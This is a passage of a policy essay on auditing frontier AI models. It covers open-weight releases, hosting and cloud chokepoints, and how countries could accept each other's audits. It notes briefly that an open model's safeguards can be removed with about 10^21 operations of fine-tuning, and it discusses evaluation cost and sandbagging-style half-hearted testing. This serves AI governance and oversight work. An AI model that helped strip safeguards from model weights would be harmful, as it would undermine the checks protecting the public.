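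The auditor should also spend more on each test than a typical attacker could afford today. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that a new capability soon becomes much cheaper to run. Suppose a cyberattack needs $10,000 of computing now and the price falls tenfold each year. In two years the attack will cost $100, and the weights will still be available. An auditor who stopped at $1,000 per test would have missed the model's ability to carry out that attack.

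Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. The framework reports that current safeguards typically fail against the full range of tampering, so requiring them to hold would block every capable open-weight model. Many companies would object, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) shows that even a leading developer of closed models opposes a blanket ban. A better rule would base a pass on how dangerous the model is once its safeguards are removed.

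Developers often answer that question by comparing their model with those already available. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. On that evidence, the release gave would-be attackers little they did not already have.

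That argument is reasonable for a single release but would make a poor general rule. If each new model may score two points higher than the best one already available, ten releases could raise the score by 20 points without any of them failing. An audit standard therefore also needs a fixed limit. *Beyond the Binary* takes the strict view that developers should not release a model if they cannot do so safely.

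### Where an incentive can act

| Who | What it could do | What would persuade it | How others could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Have an audit before releasing weights | Laws, chips, public funding | Publish from a country with no such rule |
| Hosting site | Refuse to list a powerful model without an audit report | Laws where the site operates, its reputation | Use another site or a file-sharing network |
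| Cloud provider | Offer only audited models in its catalogue | Large customers, regulators | Rent chips and load the weights themselves |
| Company that adapts the model | Test what it changed | Customers, investors, liability | Publish the adapted version anonymously |
| Business that deploys the model | Use only tested versions | Customers, insurers, regulators | Run the model privately |

The original developer is the only one that can prevent the release. Everyone else can only make an unaudited model less convenient to use.

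A hosting site could still make a difference, because most people look for models where they are easy to find. But if Hugging Face refused a model, the developer could use ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. File-sharing networks are even harder to control. When Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, someone put the weights on one within about a week.

Cloud providers have more influence over the largest models, which need expensive hardware. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. The cloud is a weak chokepoint for small models, because some of them run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). It is also weak for customers who rent bare chips, because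 the provider would have to inspect their private work to see which model they were running.

Laws are unclear or lenient about companies that adapt models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois computing total includes material modifications. It is less clear whether a start-up that modifies someone else's model must also count the original training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat the adapter as a new model's provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24. Someone could remove the safeguards with 10^21 operations, which is 0.01% of the original compute and far below the threshold. A rule for adapters should therefore depend on what they changed, especially whether they weakened a safeguard.

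A business that deploys an open-weight model can rarely afford its own audit, but it can ask its cloud provider for test results. If ten cloud providers shared a $500,000 evaluation of a popular model, each would pay $50,000. They wouldn't need the developer's permission, since the weights are public. The evaluation would come after the release, and it would not be a frontier AI audit because the evaluators could not see the training records or the developer's internal models. But businesses would learn which models need extra protection.

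### What hosts and clouds ask for now

Hugging Face, the best-known hosting site, scans files for malware and removes content that breaks its rules. Developers can choose to make users accept conditions before downloading a model. Hugging Face does not appear to require a safety audit, or any independent test of dangerous abilities, before someone uploads a model.

The big cloud companies do somewhat more for the models in their own catalogues. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it had red-teamed DeepSeek's R1 model and run safety evaluations on it before offering it to customers. Amazon's model service automatically checks for abuse. These measures protect the cloud company and its customers, but they don't require the developer to give outsiders access.

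The US government has not filled the gap. Its voluntary review of new frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The exemption may help American developers compete with Chinese ones, which make most of the leading open-weight models. But it leaves out models that developers can't recall once they are released. If the government wants more American open-weight models, it could instead offer a free test before each release and promise to finish within 30 days.

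### What remains out of reach

Suppose a developer in another country publishes a powerful model's weights and earns nothing from them. It has no sales to lose and little reason to buy insurance. Foreign courts can't easily collect damages or fines from it. If it also has its own chips and its government doesn't object, other countries have no incentive they can use to make it accept an audit. Hosting companies and cloud providers can refuse the model, but people who want to misuse it can get it elsewhere.

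A free audit might still appeal to some of these developers. In the earlier worked example, more than half of the audit's cost was lost profit, leaked secrets and the commercial damage from a bad finding. A developer that sells nothing has no profit to lose from a delay, and it is about to give away its most valuable secret anyway. Its main costs are the $1 million fee and $0.5 million of staff time. If a foundation or a government institute paid the fee, a developer that cared about its reputation among researchers might agree to an audit.

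A developer that cared more about releasing first would probably refuse a pre-release audit. Outsiders could then test the model only after its release, at the same time as anyone who wanted to misuse it. They could warn the people most at risk, such as companies whose software has flaws the model can find, but they could not take the model back.

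## Getting countries to accept each other's audits

A developer that agrees to an audit may have to repeat it in every country that requires one. Suppose five countries each require an audit that costs the developer $1 million in fees and $0.5 million in staff time. Five separate audits would cost $7.5 million. If 80% of the work is the same everywhere, one full audit plus a short supplement for each of the other four countries would cost $2.7 million. Shared audits would also require fewer auditors. By the earlier estimate, auditing ten large developers once a year takes 50 person-years, so five countries working separately would need 250, which may be most of the specialists in the field. With shared audits, they would need 90.

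Mutual recognition is an agreement by which countries accept audits or accreditations made under each other's rules. A regulator can accept only a foreign auditor's evidence and judge it under its own rules, or it can accept the auditor's verdict as well. If they share only evidence, two countries with different limits for a weapons-related test can rely on the same result and reach opposite decisions. Governments will find it much easier to share evidence than verdicts, because each keeps the right to refuse approval.

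The table shows the steps by which one audit could come to count in several countries.

| Step | What exists | What is missing for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Overlapping lists of severe risks in American and EU rules | One core list, and an agreed meaning of "independent" |
| A common standard | ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI; European standards for high-risk systems | A standard for frontier models and their developers |
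| A recognised method | Joint tests by government AI institutes | A promise to accept one another's results |
| Accredited auditors | ISO/IEC 42006, for firms that certify companies under 42001 | Accreditation in testing for dangerous abilities |
| Agreement between accreditors | A worldwide arrangement for laboratories and certifiers | A category for frontier audits |
| Acceptance by each regulator | Clauses in a few laws and bills that accept outside rules | A regulator that accepts foreign frontier audits |

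### Agreeing on which risks count

Governments check for different things, so an accurate audit report for one can leave out what another wants to know. An Illinois auditor looks only for catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice also covers harmful manipulation, which could hurt many people slightly without causing a catastrophe. Chinese officials mostly check what a chatbot tells the public.

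People also use the same word for different things. Partnership on AI and Resaro give the example of "explainability", which an engineer may take to mean a map of the features that influenced a model's output, while a governance team may expect a justification for the person affected. "Independent" could cause similar trouble. Illinois forbids financial interests between auditor and developer, while the White House accord doesn't define the word.

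Some of these differences reflect political values, so a technical committee won't resolve them. Countries could instead agree on a shared core that covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and let each government add its own modules. The EU could then require tests for manipulation even if Canada didn't. Governments may put so much into their modules that little is left to share. But even if only 40% of the work were shared, the five audits in the example would cost $5.1 million, $2.4 million less than separate audits.

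### Standards that keep up with the technology

ISO/IEC 42001 is the nearest thing to a worldwide AI standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against it, including what their auditors must know. Companies already use these certificates across borders. Anthropic got one in January 2025 from Schellman, an American firm, and a customer in Tokyo or Berlin has little reason to ask for a local one. But a certifying firm can meet ISO/IEC 42006 without employing anyone who can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

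European standards do not yet cover frontier models. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but these are for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The two bodies missed that date, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to finish the main standards by late 2026. For frontier models, developers can use the code of practice until a European standard exists.

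Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Levi and colleagues. Nobody has yet written a generally accepted standard for frontier AI audits, so the first auditors will probably borrow from finance and cybersecurity. Two firms could borrow quite different practices, so a regulator abroad would struggle to compare their reports.

International standards typically take about three years to write. A developer that releases four models a year would release 12 in that time, and tests that challenged the first might be useless for the last. Committees could reduce this problem by limiting the standard itself to things that change slowly, such as the rules on independence, access and the layout of the report. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and those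 headings won't go out of date soon. A small technical group could keep the list of tests in an annex and revise it every three months. That group would have a lot of power, so each government should have perhaps 30 days to object to a new test.

Government AI institutes have started working on shared methods. In November 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member. By July 2025, members had run three joint testing exercises, the third on AI agents.

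These exercises mostly examined testing methods, because small differences in prompts, settings or scoring can change a result. In the customer-service test described earlier, two honest institutes could have reported success rates of 60% and 25% for the same agent, depending on how they treated repeat runs. The network has helped its members find such problems, but it does not require them to accept each other's results.

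### Deciding which auditors to trust

An accreditation body checks that laboratories and certifiers are competent. Most large economies have one, such as UKAS in Britain, ANAB in the United States and CNAS in China. These bodies review one another under a worldwide arrangement, which is why a Canadian importer can often rely on a test report from a laboratory in Vietnam. ANAB and CNAS both belong to this arrangement, so American and Chinese accreditors already recognise each other's work in many fields.

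Regulators can still ignore the arrangement. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission, which oversees the approval of phones and other electronics, voted to stop recognising test laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries, including China. It estimated that laboratories in China tested about 75% of electronics for the American market. The US government is therefore unlikely to trust a Chinese state laboratory to test what information about weapons an AI model can provide.

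Accreditors first need defined qualifications for frontier AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. The endorsements would help across borders because a country might trust a foreign firm's cyber tests but not its judgement of how a company is run. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms.

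Governments may favour their own auditors to create jobs, gain influence, or protect a national champion from a harsh report. World Trade Organization rules discourage this. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members should accept foreign test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are as reliable as their own. But each country judges reliability for itself, so a determined government can nearly always find a reason to refuse.

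A board shared by several governments would make favouritism harder. A good model is the Medical Device Single Audit Program, run by regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. A manufacturer hires one approved organisation for one audit, which covers an international quality standard and the extra rules of the countries where the manufacturer sells. The regulators assess the auditing organisations together, but each decides how to respond to an audit report. Canada has required the audit for most types of device since 2019, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to join.

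A frontier AI board could begin with four or five governments and approve auditors by majority vote. If approval had to be unanimous, one member could block every auditor from another country. A member that distrusted an approved auditor could decline that auditor's reports and publish its reason. The board could also assign auditors to developers by lottery, as was done for pollution audits in Gujarat, so that neither a developer nor its government could pick a friendly auditor.

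### Secrets, export rules and rival governments

Developers fear that a foreign auditor will pass their secrets to a competitor or an intelligence service. Sharing audits reduces one part of that risk, because fewer auditors see the secrets. In the earlier example, an audit carried a 1% chance of a leak. Five audits by five firms would carry nearly a 5% chance, while one shared audit would carry a 1% chance plus the risk of sending its report to five regulators.

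The most dangerous part of a report may be the list of weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed. A foreign regulator could do its job knowing how severe each weakness is, which models it affects and when it will be fixed, while the details of how to exploit the weaknesses stayed on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would have to trust that system, so the developer should not choose it.

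Export and secrecy laws can block an audit that both the developer and the auditor want. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as exporting it to that person's country, even within the United States. Some test results are also secret. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test what information about nuclear weapons its models can produce, and a French auditor is unlikely to see the classified details. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

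Governments could remove some of these barriers with a standing licence for accredited auditors that lists what they may see and where. Auditors with a security clearance would have to run classified tests in their own country, and the foreign regulator would receive only the result.

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for years. Britain and Norway developed equipment that checks the radiation from a supposed nuclear warhead and shows only a green or red light, because the measurements could reveal the warhead's design. For AI, two governments could agree on the tests and the pass mark, run the tests on a sealed computer that neither controls alone, and release only "pass" or "fail".

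The two sides should fix the check's pass mark and limit the number of runs. If a government could choose a new pass mark each time, seven answers would be enough to locate a percentage score to within about one point, because each answer halves the remaining range. Both sides also need to know that the developer supplied the real model. An auditor can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's file, and compare it with the hash of the model in use. Someone the other side trusts still has to compute that second hash in the data centre.

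A pass-or-fail check suits a narrow question, such as whether a model can complete a particular cyberattack. It does not show whether managers ignore warnings from their safety team, so it cannot replace an audit of the company.

The United States and China may be willing to answer only narrow questions from each other. The dispute over Chinese accounting firms shows that access is possible, but reaching agreement took well over a decade and a credible threat. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, cooperated more willingly. In 1991 they set up a joint agency in which inspectors from each country check the other's facilities. But both governments had already decided to end their rivalry, which Washington and Beijing have not done.

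As a modest first step, the United States and China could agree to one test for a danger that neither government wants, such as a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. Experts from a third country that both sides can tolerate, perhaps Singapore, could run the test on one American and one Chinese model. If the trial failed, neither side would have revealed much.

### One developer and three sets of rules

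A large American developer may have signed both the White House accord and the EU code of practice and also fall under the Illinois law. It then has to satisfy three audiences, but much of the evidence overlaps.

| Evidence | Illinois | EU code | Accord | Share or repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's qualifications and financial ties | Required | Required | Undefined | Share, using the strictest rule |
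| Records of whether staff followed the safety framework | Main subject | Useful | Useful | Share |
| Review of internal controls | Required | Useful | Main subject | Share |
| Tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Useful | Required | Useful | Share |
| Tests for harmful manipulation | Not required | Required | Not required | Separate work for the EU |
| Tests of later models | Not required | Required unless an exemption applies | Unclear | Repeat for each model that needs them |
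| Conclusion | Whether the developer substantially complied | What the tests found for each risk | Whether the controls work | Three separate conclusions |
| Main reader | State officials and the public | The AI Office | A committee of the board | Three versions |

Suppose separate audits would cost $500,000 for Illinois, $700,000 for the EU and $400,000 for the accord, or $1.6 million in all. A combined audit might cost $600,000 for the shared evidence, $250,000 for the EU's extra work and $50,000 for each of the three conclusions. That comes to $1 million, a saving of more than a third.

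The developer must hire an auditor under the accord by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois duty starts in January 2028. By then, test results from February 2027 will be for an old model, although the auditor will still know the company. A developer that wants to avoid starting again should choose an auditor that already meets the Illinois rules and plan to move its yearly audit to early 2028.

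None of this requires a treaty, since the developer can give the same report to every authority. Illinois officials are entitled only to a redacted report, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that the developer must keep the full one for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers under the AI Act, so it could ask for the full report and might see more of the audit than Illinois officials do.

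A legislature can also accept foreign rules without waiting for another country to do the same. The Illinois audit law recognises only federal equivalents, but a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would recognise some EU requirements. A developer would count as meeting one of the bill's requirements if it had a similar safety protocol and agreed to follow the EU requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. One-way recognition is quick, but it would leave Illinois with less to offer if it later wanted the EU to accept Illinois audits.

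### Where governments stand

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models and common technical standards to support it. Signers also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results. That would help with the first three steps in the table.

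The declaration is much weaker on the later steps. It refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which would allow one country to recognise another's standard. But it does not mention accreditation, and no signer promises to accept another's evaluations. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The version published by the Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the urgent priorities, but the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), omits it.

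Canada's version lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies on both lists. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The two countries with most of the leading developers are therefore missing, but American companies that want to avoid repeat audits still have reason to support the work.

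Governments change their minds about such declarations. At an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, China, India and the EU supported a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable*. Britain complained that the statement did not go far enough on national security. By November 2026, Britain had signed a later Paris declaration, but China had not.

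Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to conclude an agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The UK's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those details are specific enough, accreditors could start planning around them before governments agree on a compact.

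Agreement is hard to reach in the G20 because both the United States and China belong to it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, so British negotiators may be in the slightly awkward position of asking other countries to recognise audits that Britain does not yet require. They could strengthen their case by running a trial audit with a willing developer and publishing what a foreign regulator would receive.

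The United Nations has the broadest proposal. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with credible, independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation should include "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

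A year may be enough to agree on shared definitions, but it is very little time for mutual recognition. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement did not work fully for human medicines until 2019, after American officials had assessed the inspectorate of every EU country. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to inspect, so governments should be able to move faster, but they would start with fewer experienced inspectors.

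The United States may be the hardest country to persuade. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reports that Vice President JD Vance criticised both EU regulators and the Chinese government at the February 2025 summit. That September, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. The Commerce Department has also told its AI institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

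The administration objects to foreign authorities deciding how American companies operate, but it accepts audits, since its own accord relies on them. European regulators could offer to accept evidence from American auditors, which would spare American developers repeat visits from foreign auditors. In return, the EU could ask for auditors who meet a published independence rule and for access to the full report. The accord currently provides neither, so the United States would have to strengthen its own arrangements to get the benefit.

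### A small group or everyone

If every pair of countries made its own agreement, ten countries would need 45 agreements and the 193 members of the UN would need 18,528. A single agreement that countries can join avoids this, but its founders still have to decide whether to start with a few countries or wait for everyone.

A small group of countries can begin sooner, because its members already trust one another's institutions. The group needs enough customers to interest developers, and the Paris signers probably have them. Japan, the UK, France and Canada are all large markets, and a developer would rather have one audit than four. The group should publish its conditions for joining and apply them to everyone, because outsiders could otherwise reasonably call it a trade bloc.

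A universal agreement could bring in China and would have more legitimacy with countries that have no leading developers. Partnership on AI warns that assurance practices are emerging largely in advanced economies, which leaves gaps for developing countries. But an agreement that needs every government's consent will probably be vague about auditors' access, since any government with something to hide can block it. The UN seems better suited to agreeing on definitions and reporting incidents, while smaller groups of countries work on accepting each other's audits.

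An audit recognition scheme can grow without requiring the same of every member. About 30 countries accept certificates issued under Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of technology products, but some issue none of their own. Sierra Leone could join a frontier AI scheme in the same way and read audit reports without paying for an audit institute. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) predicts that many governments will want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment, but most of them probably could not do that testing alone. Participants at the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which could let these countries repeat some tests themselves.

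Common Criteria members originally accepted each other's certificates up to the fourth of seven assurance levels. In 2014 they reduced general recognition to the second level, with exceptions for products covered by a detailed shared profile, because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce. Some European countries continued to recognise higher levels among themselves. For frontier AI, many countries could similarly accept AAL-1 evidence, while a smaller group accepts AAL-2 evidence, which involves more secrets and more judgement.

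### Keeping standards from falling to the weakest

Mutual recognition gives developers a reason to look for the most lenient country. If a strict audit costs $3.5 million in one member country and a lenient one costs $1 million in another, and both give access to the same markets, most developers will choose the cheaper one. Auditors in the strict country then lose business, and their government comes under pressure to relax its rules.

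Something like this happened with medical devices in Europe. A manufacturer could get approval from a private body in any EU country and then sell throughout the bloc. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a company with a dangerous artificial hip and found bodies willing to approve it. Two years earlier, French inspectors had discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A German body had certified the company's quality system, and the company had hidden the silicone from visiting auditors. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received its implants.

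The EU responded by having teams from several countries jointly assess the approval bodies, and by requiring unannounced visits to manufacturers. Some bodies lost their approval or stopped certifying the riskiest devices. Those remedies would suit frontier AI, but it would be better to adopt them before the first scandal. Joint assessments are especially important because a government has little reason to expose a weak auditor that brings in foreign business.

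Countries could also assign each developer a lead regulator, perhaps where most of its safety staff work. That would stop developers from looking for a lenient regulator, but it could leave a developer with one that wants to protect it, so other members should be able to repeat a sample of the tests. If they repeated a tenth of the tests and got noticeably worse results than one country's auditors had reported, they could stop accepting new reports from those auditors until someone explained the difference.

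If countries share only audit evidence, strict ones have less to fear, because they can still reject a model that a lenient regulator has approved. But a lenient auditor could understate a model's dangerous abilities by testing half-heartedly, so the agreement should set a minimum computing budget for each test and require auditors to report how much computing power they used.
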